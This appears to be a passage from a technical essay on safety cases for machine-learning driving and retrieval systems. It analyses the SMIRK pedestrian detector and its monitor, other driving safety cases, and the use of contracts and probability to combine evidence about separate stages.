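The team scripted 616 scenarios for each of the eight suitable human figures in the simulator's catalogue. The figure crosses the road from the left in 280 of them and from the right in another 280, with each set covering every combination of four speeds, seven angles and ten distances from the car. In the other 56 it walks parallel to the road, towards the car or away from it. This gives $8 \times 616 = 4{,}928$ pedestrian scenarios. The team also scripted 20 scenarios for each of five basic shapes, which stand in for everything on the road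 that is not a pedestrian. AI Sweden, which hosts the data, describes these shapes as grey on its *SMIRK Dataset* page.

The team then divided the figures so that none appeared in more than one data set:

| Data set | People | Shapes |
|---|---|---|
| Development | Man in casual clothes, woman in business casual, man in business clothes | Cylinder |
| Internal test | Woman in casual clothes, man in business casual | Sphere, cone |
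| Verification | Woman in business clothes, child, male construction worker | Cube, pyramid |

Simulated images vary very little, so a detector could score well by memorising a figure that appeared in both training and testing. Using different figures for training and testing makes the test much more demanding, and this choice later revealed the monitor's main weakness.

However, the training data contain no children or construction workers, though the operational design domain includes both. One data requirement is to include images of every type of pedestrian, and the team met it only for the eight figures combined. That may be enough for verification, but the model has to recognise two types of pedestrian it was not trained on.

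To balance the data, the team chose an overall mix of pedestrians similar to that in fatal pedestrian accidents in Sweden, then raised the share of women to avoid a possible bias. The final mix was 12.5% children, 50% men and 37.5% women, but the development data contain only two men and one woman.

The images also have a smaller gap in completeness. The requirements cover pedestrians at speeds from 0 to 15 km/h, but the slowest pedestrian in the scripts moves at 1 m/s (3.6 km/h). The car is also stationary in all the scenarios that produced these images. Later tests of the whole system partly make up for this by including stationary pedestrians and a moving car.

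The simulator produces nearly perfect labels because it records which pixels belong to the pedestrian, so nobody has to draw boxes by hand or settle disagreements about them. Automatic checks compare new images with the existing set, for example to catch a batch that is much darker than the rest.

### Training the detector and the monitor

The team trained the detector from scratch on about 80% of the development data and used the rest for tuning. It kept all images from the same video in one set so that almost identical images would not appear in both.

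The detector gives each box a confidence score, and boxes that score above a threshold count as pedestrians. A higher threshold gives fewer false alarms but more misses. The team chose 0.448 because it produced 0.1% false positives per image on the 27,843 tuning images. The team describes this as leaving a safety margin, although 0.1% is the limit itself. On the internal test images, which had new people and new shapes, the detector alone exceeded the limit, with a rate of 0.42% within 80 m, so the case depends on the monitor.

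The monitor is an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a much smaller set of numbers, here 1,024, and then tries to rebuild it. Since it has practised only on the training images, it should rebuild similar images well and unfamiliar ones badly. If $x_i$ are the original values in the image and $x'_i$ the rebuilt ones, the error is

$$e = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i - x'_i)^2,$$

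and the monitor rejects the image if $e$ exceeds 0.004.

At first the team gave the monitor the whole camera image. That version showed promise at detecting major changes such as nightfall or heavy fog, but a small object changed the total error too little for the monitor to reject the basic shapes. The team then gave the monitor only the contents of the detector's box, stretched to a fixed shape, and it was able to reject the basic shapes. The team reports no test of whether the new version can still detect night or fog, either of which would take the car outside its operational design domain.

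The monitor was also unreliable at close range, probably because few training images show a pedestrian close to the car, so the team switched it off for objects less than 10 m away. At longer distances, once the monitor has rejected an object, the system ignores it whatever later images show. The team justifies this by noting that each scenario contains only one object. The rule makes ghost braking less likely, but one mistaken rejection can prevent the car from braking for a person during the whole approach.

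### What the independent tests found

Engineers from Infotiv, a company that took no part in developing the model, led the tests on the verification data. They compared the detector's box with the correct one by dividing the area where the boxes overlapped by the total area they covered. A detection counted as correct if this ratio was at least 0.5 and as a false positive otherwise.

A false positive in this sense is not always a false alarm. If the detector finds a real pedestrian but draws the box much too small, the detection counts as a false positive, even though braking would be the right response. Project members found this confusing, and the team recommends that other projects train their staff on what the measures mean.

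These are the main results:

| Measure on the verification data | Limit | Detector alone | Detector with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians found within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False positives per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |

(The team divided by all the images, including some without a pedestrian. Counting only images that contain one raises the 3.2% to 3.4% and the 94.4% to 98.0%, so the verdicts stay the same.)

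The monitor achieved its main purpose, reducing the false positives within 80 m from 330 to 23 and rejecting every basic shape. But it also raised the number of missed pedestrians within 50 m from 165 to 2,927.

All of the 2,762 extra misses happened within 50 m of the car, which is the worst place for them. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* argues that tests should concentrate on people near the vehicle, since missing someone directly ahead matters more than missing someone in a distant crowd. The images were not difficult either, as at least 2,700 of the monitor's misses were people in full view. The detector's own misses at this range seem to have been people only partly in the picture.

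The results for each figure show who these people were:

| Figure | Images with the figure | Missed by detector alone | Missed with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construction worker | 67,609 | 54 | 2,600 |
| Woman in business clothes | 67,569 | 74 | 87 |
| Child | 67,534 | 4,126 | 4,329 |

The team labels the first two rows "male" and "female", but each contains a single pedestrian figure, so they do not show that the monitor performs worse on men than on women. The construction worker accounts for 2,546 of the 2,762 extra misses, or 92%. The child was a problem mainly for the detector, and more than 90% of the child's misses were at distances over 80 m, where the child covers only a few pixels.

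The overall miss rate of 3.2% hides a much higher one for the worker. The published tables do not give his rate within 50 m, but it is easy to estimate. All three figures appear in the same 616 scenarios, so about a third of the 87,012 images with a pedestrian within 50 m should show him. The monitor's mistakes alone then give a miss rate of

$$\frac{2{,}546}{29{,}000} \approx 8.8\%,$$

which is above the 7% limit.

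The team checked the limits separately for children, whom it considered the most troublesome group, and found that only 0.81% were missed within 50 m. With the monitor switched on, however, the worker was more troublesome than the children at that distance, and the team did not report the same check for the worker. The team concluded that the component met all its requirements.

Read literally, the conclusion can be defended because the 7% limit applies to all pedestrians together. But the component must also recognise pedestrians whatever their appearance, and one of the three pedestrian figures does not meet the limit because of how the monitor responds to it. A reviewer would therefore have good reason to reject the claim about appearance.

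The team does not explain the worker's result. Most likely, the monitor treated him as unfamiliar because he is dressed unlike the three people in the training data. If so, two of the requirements conflict in his case, because the component must identify every pedestrian but also reject anything that does not resemble the training data. Adding workers to the training data could solve this, but the team would then need a different worker for verification, and the catalogue has only one.

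In the developers' internal tests, the monitor raised the number of misses within 50 m only from 173 to 193, so they had no warning of the problem. Similar results on the verification data would have made the monitor seem to have almost no drawback.

### Why a result for the detector is not a result for the component

If the team had tested only the detector, even a sound test would have led them to estimate that the component misses 0.18% of pedestrians within 50 m, which is too low by a factor of about 18. Their estimate of false positives would have been too high by a factor of about 14. The car acts on the combined output of the detector and the monitor, so evidence about the component has to come from tests with both running at the car's settings.

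Even the combined figures do not give the chance that the car fails to brake, because they count images and a rejection is permanent. The car would ignore the worker on only a few approaches if his rejected images came in long runs from a few scenarios, but on far more than 8.8% of approaches if they were scattered across many. A count of rejections per scenario would show which is the case, but the published tables do not include one.

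The false-positive rate also depends on the mix of scenarios the team chose for the test set. Subtracting the images from scenarios with the three human figures leaves 1,000 images, all from scenarios with cubes and pyramids. The detector produced 456 false positives on these, so it mistook a grey shape for a pedestrian almost half the time. The rate for the whole set is only 0.21% within 80 m because nearly all the images come from scenarios with people.

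This strengthens the case for a monitor, because a detector that so often mistakes a cube or pyramid for a person needs some protection against ghost braking. It does not show that this particular monitor is good enough. To compare the two harms, the team would need to know how often drivers meet construction workers and how often they meet objects that the detector mistakes for people, and the data set's proportions do not provide this.

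### Two collisions in 25 scenarios

The team also tested the whole system in 38 scenarios, with the radar, component and brakes working together while the car was moving. A pedestrian appeared in 25 and a basic shape in the other 13. The team repeated the scenarios with random changes of up to 10% in the numerical settings.

The car started braking at the first possible moment in all 25 pedestrian scenarios. It avoided a collision in 23, though in one of those it stopped only a metre from the pedestrian. It never braked in the scenarios with shapes. The component's longest processing time was about 52 milliseconds, within the limit of 100.

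In one of the two collisions, the pedestrian started 15 m ahead of the car, which braked from 11 m/s to 3.1 m/s before the impact. In the other, a woman started 20 m away and ran towards the car, which was initially travelling at 16 m/s and hit her at 15.99 m/s.

The team attributes the collisions to the short distances, but this may not fully explain the second one. If the woman ran at 3 m/s, the car had about one second before the impact. In the other collision, the car must have decelerated at an average of at least 3.7 m/s² to lose so much speed within 15 m. Braking that hard for one second would have reduced its speed by nearly 4 m/s, but in the second collision it barely slowed. The component recognised the woman immediately, so the problem was probably in the brakes, the simulator or the code between them. A safety case would have to explain this only if it covered the whole car rather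 than the component alone.

Neither collision violated the top requirement, which is only that the car must start braking when a collision is imminent. The car did so both times. The requirement does not specify how many collisions SMIRK must prevent or how much it must reduce the impact speed, so the car could meet it and still hit people.

The settings for pedestrians allow 2,430 combinations, and the team used a standard technique for selecting a small number in which every pair of settings occurs at least once. The team says its 25 scenarios achieve this, but they cannot, because six kinds of pedestrian and five crossing angles already make 30 pairs, and each scenario covers only one of them. The construction worker appears in four scenarios, and he never stands still, starts in the middle of the road or meets a car driving faster than 13 m/s. SMIRK braked for him all four times, but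 if it had a 9% chance of missing him on each approach, it would still do so about 69% of the time.

### Where the argument needs more support

The verification data contain 208,884 images from only 1,888 scenarios, 1,848 with people and 40 with shapes. Each pedestrian scenario supplies about 112 images, taken a tenth of a second apart. Successive images tend to share the same errors, so treating them as independent trials would make the error rates look much more certain than they are. The sample is even smaller for a claim about appearance, because the team tested only three new people.

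The requirement on repeated misses also conflicts with the results tables. It allows the component to miss a pedestrian more than once in at most 1% of sequences of five images, but the tables use a limit of 3%. With the monitor switched on, 2.3% of the sequences in the verification data failed, which is within the limit in the tables but not the one in the requirement. The detector alone failed in only 0.13%, so here too the monitor makes the difference between meeting the 1% limit and exceeding it. Peer review did not catch the mismatch. The team may have mistyped one of the numbers, but the safety case needs to establish which limit is right, because the verdict depends on it.

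A more serious weakness is that the monitor lacks a complete argument. The team's GSN diagrams divide the claim about identifying pedestrians into claims about performance and robustness, which are supported by test results. The claim about rejecting unfamiliar input rests directly on the monitor's design. The argument about training concerns the detector, and the development log explains the choice of detector and its settings. The team describes the monitor's design elsewhere but includes no claim that an autoencoder is a suitable type of model or that 0.004 is a suitable threshold.

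The monitor is a trained model, and it can cause one of the two hazards, so it needs the same treatment as the detector. The missing part of the argument could look like this:

```
CLAIM M1     The monitor does not make the component miss
             too many pedestrians.
  CLAIM M2     Its training data include every type of
               pedestrian in the operational design domain.
  CLAIM M3     The type of model and the threshold suit
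               the task.
  CLAIM M4     It wrongly rejects no more than a stated share
               of each type of pedestrian within 50 m.
  CLAIM M5     Making a rejection permanent does not leave
               too many approaches without braking.
```

M2 is false for SMIRK because its training data include no children or construction workers. The results for the construction worker count against M4 unless the team would accept a rate of almost 9%. The published tables don't show whether M5 is true. If the team had written these claims down before the tests, the construction worker result would have been hard to overlook.

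The deployment argument also relies on the monitor to detect erroneous input, after which the system leaves control with the driver. This is a good response to a cube, but if the monitor rejects the construction worker, the hazard is the same as missing a pedestrian. The argument then depends on a driver who has not yet braked with less than four seconds left before impact.

The claim that the tests were independent is also only partly true. Infotiv led the model tests, but the paper's first three authors decided whether the system tests had met the two main component requirements. They came from RISE and Semcon, the organisations that had developed the model. Each test drive was logged, which limited how much they had to rely on judgement.

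### What the simulator leaves out

The team acknowledges many of the limits. The most important for ghost braking concerns negative examples, which are images of things the detector should not report. A camera on a real road records bins, dogs, signs and shadows without anyone planning it, but SMIRK's simulated world contains only what someone has scripted. Only about 2% of the development images contain no pedestrian, and most of those show an empty road. The team found that even a few images of cylinders were essential for teaching the detector to tell people from shapes, and it considers how to specify negative examples for simulated data an open question. The finding that SMIRK never brakes for the wrong object is therefore limited to four kinds of basic shape.

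The radar is also simplified. All pedestrians have one radar signature, and all the shapes have another. The team accepts that more realistic signatures might have changed the system results. It also cites its earlier research, in which similar tests produced considerably different results in two simulators. The team expects the requirements to carry over to a real car but thinks the work on data and deployment would change the most.

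The safety case does not cover security, and neither does ISO 21448. Nobody examined whether a printed pattern could fool the detector, or whether an attacker could make the monitor reject a pedestrian, which would require no change to the detector.

The score that YOLOv5 uses by default to choose among versions of a model depends mostly on how tightly the boxes fit. The SMIRK team used a simpler score that accepts any box with an overlap of at least 0.5, partly because reviewers would find it easier to understand. The team considered including fairness between groups of people but decided against it for the same reason. A score that included the performance of the detector and monitor together on each type of pedestrian might have led to a different threshold, if the tuning data contained those types.

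The team also found that its industrial partners were very reluctant to attach their names to anything that might suggest legal liability. It therefore removed most of the record of which partner had contributed what, and it acknowledges that this weakens the work. The loss matters because reviewers of a safety case often want to know who made a decision and whether they were qualified to make it.

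Hosting the data was also difficult. *SMIRK* (Socha, Borg and Henriksson, 2022) describes all the training data as publicly available, but AI Sweden offers the data set to its partners, so other reviewers may have to rely on the published tables. On its page, AI Sweden also calls the argument and its 34 artifacts "proof that SMIRK's ML component has achieved its safety goals". This claim is too strong. The artifacts show that the team completed the AMLAS process, but the results for the construction worker contradict part of the argument.

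The system would also need new evidence for busier roads. Gu, Cabrero-Daniel and colleagues (2025), in *PCICF*, note that single pedestrians do not represent what a car meets at a city crossing. They extended the data with 104 patterns of people crossing alone or in groups of up to three from either side. They also report that YOLO detectors are relatively weak at separating people who stand close together. Extending SMIRK's safety case to such crossings would take more than new images, because the rule that makes a rejection permanent assumes only one object is in view. With several people on the road, the software would have to track which one the monitor had rejected, or a mistake about one person could stop the car from braking for another.

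## Cases for other driving systems

SMIRK's detector learned from labelled images, which is the kind of training AMLAS assumes. Other driving systems fit the method less well. A vehicle may learn by trial and error or take instructions from its passengers, or the people writing its safety case may have had no part in building its software.

### A delivery vehicle that learns by trial and error

In reinforcement learning, a model tries actions in an environment and receives a numerical reward after each one. Training adjusts its behaviour so that it collects more reward. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* demonstrates AMLAS-RL on a simulated two-wheeled vehicle that delivers goods. The vehicle must reach a goal before its energy runs out, while avoiding one obstacle and limiting its time in eight unsafe zones. The simulator places everything at random at the start of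 each trial.

AMLAS-RL changes the data stage most. AMLAS normally produces three data sets here, but this vehicle creates its own examples by driving, so the team writes three plans instead, for training, internal testing and verification. The four data requirements now apply mainly to the simulator. For example, accuracy means that the simulated vehicle moves as a real one would, and balance means that training puts the vehicle in each kind of situation often enough.

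The reward function belongs to the next stage, model learning. At each timestep $t$, the vehicle receives

$$R_t = \beta\,(D_{t-1} - D_t) - c_t,$$

where $D_t$ is its distance from the goal and $\beta$ scales the reward for getting closer. The cost $c_t$ is 0.1 in an unsafe zone and 10 for hitting the obstacle.

This reward formula also affects which examples the vehicle is trained on. Once the vehicle learns that collisions are heavily penalized, it keeps away from the obstacle, so later trials contain fewer examples of driving close to it. Unlike a new training objective for a camera detector, which leaves the images unchanged, a new reward function changes the data, so the team cannot finish arguing that the data are complete and balanced until it has settled the reward. The researchers acknowledge this overlap and leave it for future work. The safety case would benefit from a claim about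 the situations the vehicle actually met in training, supported by a log of them.

The verification team ran 500 ordinary trials and 250 that began 0.2 to 0.3 metres from the obstacle. It also built a simplified probability model from 5,000 trials and used software to calculate the same rates from that model.

| Measure | Requirement | Ordinary trials | Starts near the obstacle | Probability model |
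|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal with energy left | At least 60% | 60.8% | 57.6% | 60.4% |
| Average timesteps in unsafe zones | At most 20 per mission | 15.51 | 23.48 | 17.52 |
| Hit the obstacle | At most 10% | 5.4% | 7.6% | 5.8% |

The vehicle failed two requirements when it started near the obstacle. Too little practice at close range would explain the failures, but the researchers did not test this. They advise returning to the data stage to revise the plans. If the collision penalty kept the vehicle from practising at close range, the team would also have to change the reward function.

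The passes are also less convincing than they look. With 500 trials, the margin of error on the success rate is about four percentage points either way, so a vehicle that succeeds 57% of the time could plausibly score 60.8%. The limit of 20 timesteps in unsafe zones applies to each mission, but the team reports an average of 15.5, so many missions could have exceeded the limit. The reward function doesn't include this limit either, since it subtracts the same 0.1 for every timestep in an unsafe zone, including those past the twentieth.

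Two of the printed formulas contain slips that a reviewer would need to resolve. The reward formula gives the costs a negative sign and then subtracts them, which would reward collisions. One formal property requires the vehicle to hit the obstacle in at least 60% of missions, because the codes for a collision and for reaching the goal are swapped. The results suggest that the software is correct, but a safety case should include the formulas the team actually used.

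### A prediction component that other people built

Baidu Apollo is open-source driving software with more than 28 machine-learning models. *LLM-Based Safety Case Generation for Baidu Apollo*, by Odu, Belle and Wang, presents a safety case for the component that predicts where nearby vehicles and pedestrians will go next. The researchers work at York University in Toronto, not the University of York in England, which developed AMLAS.

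The safety case was written after the developers had finished the component, using the public code and published papers. It therefore uses only the scoping, safety requirements and deployment stages, following an earlier case for a small research car. Outsiders can write a case this way, but it leaves out the arguments about data, learning and verification. A reviewer could not tell from it whether the training data included, for example, pedestrians who stop halfway across a road.

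The remaining stages also lack depth. In their hazard analysis, the researchers combined each of the component's five functions with the word "wrongly", as in "wrongly predicts the future position of an obstacle". That word does not prompt analysts to consider a prediction that arrives too late or not at all. The case also assumes that obstacles act independently, though pedestrians often step back because a car is coming.

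The performance requirement limits the average error in predicted positions to 0.001 metres. Nobody could plausibly predict a pedestrian's movements to within a millimetre, and the study reports no measurement against this limit. For the deployment stage, AMLAS expects a log of erroneous behaviour. The researchers assume that no erroneous behaviour occurred and cite integration tests without giving figures.

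Two of the three researchers reviewed the draft. They rated it on nine criteria, such as clarity, from 1 (very high) to 5 (very low). Their average ratings were 1.33 and 1.22, but they agreed only moderately on individual criteria. After revision, the case had 38 GSN elements, including 15 claims and five references to evidence.

The researchers then asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to write the same case. They ran each of two prompts five times. The detailed prompt supplied the AMLAS patterns, formatting rules, an example from another system, and information about Apollo that included artifacts from the human-written case. The short prompt asked only for a safety case for the component, laid out as a tree. The table gives the average similarity to the human-written case, where 1 is a perfect match.

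| Measure | Detailed prompt | Short prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match of the text | 0.386 | 0.014 |
| BLEU, which counts shared sequences of words | 0.47 | 0.01 |
| Similarity of meaning | 0.82 | 0.212 |

The detailed prompt clearly brought the output closer to the human version. But it also gave the model much of the material for the answer, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of that material from the effects of the patterns, rules and example.

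One of the study's questions was whether a language model can outperform human experts, but these measures cannot show this because they use the human case as the correct answer. If GPT-4o had replaced the one-millimetre limit with a realistic one, its score would probably have fallen. *Automatic Instantiation of Assurance Cases from Patterns Using Large Language Models* (Odu, 2024) concluded that the models still fell short of experts and recommended that people and models share the work. GPT-4o is now several generations old, so its scores are a poor guide to what current models could write.

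### A driving model that takes instructions

SimLingo is a model that drives a simulated car using images from a forward-facing camera and can also follow instructions in ordinary language. Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems*, propose GSN patterns for such models. (VLA stands for vision-language-action.)

The new hazards come from passengers asking for something dangerous. A passenger might tell the car to reverse while somebody is behind it, to overtake when there is no room, or to speed up at a yellow light. The car may work exactly as designed and still cause a crash by obeying. The same instruction can be safe on an empty road and dangerous a minute later, so a list of forbidden instructions would not be enough.

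Yu and colleagues therefore rewrote the hazard analysis, on which the scoping and safety requirements depend. They considered nine driving situations, including intersections, lane changes, U-turns and reversing, and asked what would happen in each if the car obeyed a dangerous instruction. They also added "safe events", which describe the expected result when the car follows a safe instruction.

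One of the two patterns is an argument that the car rejects dangerous instructions, and the other is an argument that it accepts suitable ones. Both divide the claim by driving situation until the evidence can support each part directly. For overtaking, useful evidence would be tests that give the car the same instruction with and without oncoming traffic. In this method, engineers look for evidence in the system's documentation, but the steps do not set a number of tests or a tolerable failure rate.

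Safe events receive no risk rating, which seems a mistake. Yu and colleagues argue for accepting safe instructions partly because the car needs to reach its destination without too many penalty points in the simulator. But if a passenger shouts "stop" after seeing a child that the camera missed, refusing a safe instruction could be the more dangerous error.

The evidence available for SimLingo is not enough to complete these patterns. In *SimLingo*, Renz, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained the model on alternative versions of recorded scenes. Software calculated what would happen if the car followed a different instruction, then labelled the instruction safe or unsafe. The calculation assumed that other road users would keep to their recorded paths, so some labels may be wrong where another driver would have reacted.

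A setting called the Dreamer flag controls how the model treats these instructions. The model plans how it would follow any instruction when the flag is on, even one to hit an object, but is supposed to reject unsafe instructions when it is off. Renz and colleagues report an average success rate of 73% at following instructions with the flag on. This figure cannot support a claim about how well the model rejects unsafe instructions, because the test counts steering towards an object as a success when that was the instruction.

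The safety case assumes that SimLingo is in "action mode", which presumably means that the flag is off. For a real car, this would need a serving claim with evidence that nobody can switch the flag on during a journey. The camera faces forward and cannot show whether the space behind the car is clear, so no amount of training on its images would support the claim about reversing. Renz and colleagues also found that the model could not follow an instruction to make a U-turn, another of the nine situations.

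The case's top claim is that SimLingo is sufficiently safe to use in its stated context, the simulator. In the main driving test, the model completed about 67% of 220 short routes without an infraction, but only 53% of the tasks that required it to give way. These results count against the top claim even without dangerous instructions from a passenger. Yu and colleagues plan further patterns for ambiguous or malicious instructions and for inconsistent perception.

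### Cases behind vehicles on the road

Aurora's driverless truck is the best-documented example from a deployed product, though its full safety case is not public. Aurora's *Welcome to Safety Case 101* describes a framework of hundreds of claims, which the company adapts for each use, vehicle and operating area. For example, a case for test trucks needs claims about how the company hires and trains the people supervising them, while a driverless case instead has to show that the truck can handle problems that the supervisors would otherwise handle.

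Aurora calls a safety case closed when it has dealt with all the claims in it. The company reported that the case for its Dallas to Houston route was 97% closed at the end of October 2024, and according to Autonomous Vehicle International, it closed the case before starting driverless operations. A percentage like this is hard to interpret, since the last 3% could contain the most serious risks.

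Aurora's *Driverless Safety Report 2025* (2025) describes some of the evidence. The company's trucks rarely or never meet people lying in the road on highways, so it staged this on test tracks to fill the gap in its data. It also simulated fatal truck collisions that happened on the launch route from 2018 to 2022. In 29 of them, Aurora's system could have been driving the vehicle that started the collision, and the company concluded that the system would have prevented all 29. This is encouraging, but crashes by human drivers cannot reveal mistakes that only a machine would make.

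A board of Aurora's senior leaders decides whether to release the system. If a requirement fails its tests, the board can have the risk removed or reduced, or accept it. An outsider therefore cannot tell from a closed safety case how many risks the board accepted. TÜV SÜD, a testing and certification company, spent two months auditing how Aurora manages safety, but the audit did not assess the truck's safety case. Government Technology quotes Amy Witherite, a Texas traffic-safety lawyer, who was concerned that the report lacked specific details.

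Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, published its safety-case method in 2023. Waymo (2025) reports that the company later explained the twelve criteria it uses to judge whether a release is safe to deploy. It also reports outside reviews of parts of the company's safety work, including TÜV SÜD's evaluation of its programme for first responders. Waymo has far more operating evidence than any of the research cases. Waymo (2026) found 93% fewer injury-causing crashes involving pedestrians across 270 million driverless miles. This is strong evidence about the system's past performance, but it cannot show which claims about data or training were sound, or whether they still hold after an update.

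Public access to safety data can also depend on regulators. *Pressured by Tesla, European Regulators Keep 'Full Self-Driving' Safety Data Secret* (Kirkham and Mannes, 2026) reports that authorities withheld the data for a system that the Netherlands had already approved.

The table compares the three research cases with Aurora's.

| Case | Complete evidence? | Independent assessment? | Real-world operation? | Serving argument? |
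|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery vehicle | No; two requirements failed near the obstacle | Separate verification team in the example; no outside review | No | Deployment tests described but not run |
| Apollo component | No; three AMLAS stages missing | No; two of the researchers reviewed it | Apollo is in commercial use, but the case has no driving data | Deployment stage assumes no errors |
| SimLingo | No; evidence on rejecting instructions is missing | None reported | No | Assumes the right mode |
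| Aurora's truck | Complete according to Aurora; not public | Of safety management only | Yes | Controls described; full argument not public |

Aurora's safety case comes closest to covering serving. Aurora tracks software and hardware versions so that each truck runs a tested combination, and it has procedures for faults and remote assistance. The hospital would need similar controls for its assistant.

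None of the published arguments covers retrieval, but maps raise a similar problem. The Apollo case assumes that the data on the car's position and surroundings are accurate and current. When one of Aurora's trucks finds an unexpected lane closure, the company can update its map and send the change to all its other trucks. A wrong update could affect the whole fleet, so the safety case needs a claim that map updates are correct and current, much like the claim about the hospital's documents.

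## How claims about separate stages combine

Suppose the hospital has shown that its documents are accurate, that its search software finds the right passages, that its model copies doses correctly and that its ward computers run the tested version. A reviewer could accept all four claims and still doubt that a nurse gets the right answer, because each stage depends on what the previous one delivers. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes as an open challenge how to get from evidence about components to a claim about the system. Engineers can address part of this challenge by using contracts to check that the stages fit together and probability to estimate how often the whole chain works.

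### Contracts between stages

A contract states what a stage assumes about its input and what it then guarantees about its output. The hospital could write four, following one question through the assistant:

| Step | Assumes | Guarantees | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Pharmacists have reviewed the document | The document gives the right dose and warnings | 98% |
| Search | The collection contains a right document for the question | The model receives the passage with the dose and its warnings | 95% |
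| Model | The passages include the right one, complete with warnings | The answer gives the dose and warnings as the passage does | 97% |
| Serving | The tested model has produced a complete answer | The nurse sees that answer unchanged | 99.9% |

(The rates are only examples. Researchers have measured how often real retrieval systems fail, and the hospital would need such figures for its own documents.)

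The stages fit together if each guarantee covers what the next stage assumes. Suppose the search contract required only a passage containing the dose. The software might split documents into short passages, leaving the warning about failing kidneys in the passage after the dose. The search would meet its contract, the model would copy its passage perfectly, and the nurse would get the dose without the warning. Separate tests of the two stages could miss this, but comparing the two contracts would reveal the gap.

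*ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) defines a contract as a pair $(A, G)$ of an assumption and a guarantee. A run of the system satisfies the contract if $A \Rightarrow G$, that is, if the guarantee holds or the assumption is false. The model therefore satisfies its contract even when it receives an outdated passage and repeats a dangerous dose. This is a reasonable way to assign responsibility, but the hospital also needs evidence of how often each assumption is true.

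Contracts help less when a system chooses its own steps. *Beyond Component Testing* (2026) argues that for AI agents, component and contract tests remain valid within their own scope but are not enough by themselves to support a claim about a whole run. The hospital's assistant is an easier case because it takes the same four steps for every question.

### Multiplying successes and adding failures

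The chain works only if all four steps succeed. Let $S$, $R$, $M$ and $V$ stand for success at the source, the search, the model and serving. Then

$$\Pr(\text{all succeed}) = \Pr(S)\,\Pr(R\mid S)\,\Pr(M\mid S,R)\,\Pr(V\mid S,R,M)$$

$$= 0.98 \times 0.95 \times 0.97 \times 0.999 \approx 0.902.$$

Each vertical bar means "given that". The calculation is exact only if the hospital measures each rate on questions where every earlier step has succeeded. Testing the model separately, with pharmacists picking the right passage for every question by hand, could give a different figure from the one the formula needs. That test would include questions where the search fails, and the questions that the search handles well may be more clearly worded and so easier for the model too.

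Adding the failure rates avoids this difficulty. They total $2 + 5 + 3 + 0.1 = 10.1\%$, so the chain succeeds at least 89.9% of the time. This lower bound does not require the stages to be independent, because at worst every failure falls on a different question. It also holds if the hospital measures each rate over all questions. Vin and colleagues use the same rule to combine contracts. If two contracts hold with probabilities of at least $p_1$ and $p_2$, both hold with probability at least $p_1 + p_2 - 1$.

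The hospital can also work backwards from a total. *TRAQ* (Li, Lee and colleagues, 2023) does this for question answering with retrieval. It starts with an acceptable error rate, say 10%, and divides it between the search and the language model. The search returns enough passages to keep the rate at which it misses the right one within its share, and the model produces a set of possible answers for each passage. By the adding rule, the combined set contains a correct answer at least 90% of the time. Any division of the 10% gives the same guarantee, so the software looks for the one that produces the smallest sets. This and other tuning made the sets 16.2% smaller on average than in a simpler version.

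Li and colleagues tested the guarantee only on questions for which the right passage was among the top 20 results and the model gave a correct answer at least once in 30 attempts. If one in ten of a hospital's questions did not meet these conditions, a 90% guarantee for the rest would amount to only 81% overall. Li and colleagues also counted an answer as correct if it shared enough words with the reference answer, so "50 mg twice daily" could pass when the reference answer was "5 mg twice daily". A set containing both doses would satisfy the guarantee but would not help the nurse choose between them.

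Two similar rules apply to confidence in claims, which is a different quantity from the performance they describe. If the hospital is 99% confident that the search finds the right passage at least 95% of the time, the 95% describes the search and the 99% describes the evidence. When the supporting claims are independent and together logically guarantee the claim above them, *Assurance 2.0* (2020) multiplies the confidence in each. When the reasoning falls short of a guarantee, it uses the sum of the doubts as an upper limit on the total doubt, which is often very cautious. With 25 claims and 1% doubt about each, the total could reach 25%. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) warns about this build-up in large arguments, and many practitioners dispute whether anyone should put a number on confidence in a whole case.

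### When stages fail for the same reason

Teams often multiply overall success rates as if the stages were independent. For the search and the model alone, this gives $0.95 \times 0.97 = 92.2\%$. But misspelled medicine names might cause failures at both stages. The share of questions on which both stages succeed ranges from 92%, if their failures never coincide, to 95%, if the search fails on every question that the model fails on.

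In a simple chain, then, a shared cause makes the multiplied figure too low, which is the safer error. *Two-Sided Conformal Evidence Sets for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) gives a measured example of how cautious the adding rule can be. The method collects one set of passages that support a statement and another that refute it, and each set should include valid evidence at least 95% of the time. By the adding rule, both should do so at least 90% of the time. In a test on 1,196 statements, both did so 92.1% of the time. Shared causes may explain only part of the difference, since the individual sets also tended to exceed their targets.

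The danger comes when a safety case relies on a backup. Suppose the hospital adds a second language model that compares each answer with the retrieved passages, and it catches 90% of the errors planted in a test. The original chain fails on 9.8% of questions, so multiplying by the 10% of errors that the checker missed suggests that only about 1% of answers would still be wrong.

But the checker reads the same passages as the first model. If the search returns an outdated document or a passage about the wrong medicine, the wrong answer matches the text and the checker accepts it. These two causes account for 6.9 of the 9.8 percentage points. Serving errors, which account for 0.1 points, occur after the check. The checker can reduce only the model's own mistakes, from 2.8 points to about 0.3. The assistant would still fail on about 7.3% of questions, seven times the rate calculated by multiplication.

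A checker that looked up doses in a separate national reference could catch some of the other errors. The hospital should still measure how many errors of each kind the checker catches and how many good answers it blocks, because a check can also cause harm. SMIRK's monitor, for example, rejected pedestrians whom the detector had found.

### The price of testing each stage separately

Suppose the hospital wants to show that fewer than 1 answer in 1,000 is wrong. (The example assistant fails about once in ten questions, so it would need a great deal of improvement first.) If the true rate were exactly 1 in 1,000, the chance of passing $n$ independent tests without a failure would be $0.999^n$. For 95% confidence this chance must be at most 5%, so

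$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.999} \approx 2{,}995.$$

About 3,000 failure-free tests of the whole assistant would therefore be enough, provided the questions represent real use.

Testing the stages separately costs far more. If the hospital divides the permitted failure rate equally among four stages, each gets 1 in 4,000. The 5% doubt also has to be divided, because each stage might pass by luck, so each gets 1.25%. The calculation for one stage is then

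$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.0125}{\ln 0.99975} \approx 17{,}500.$$

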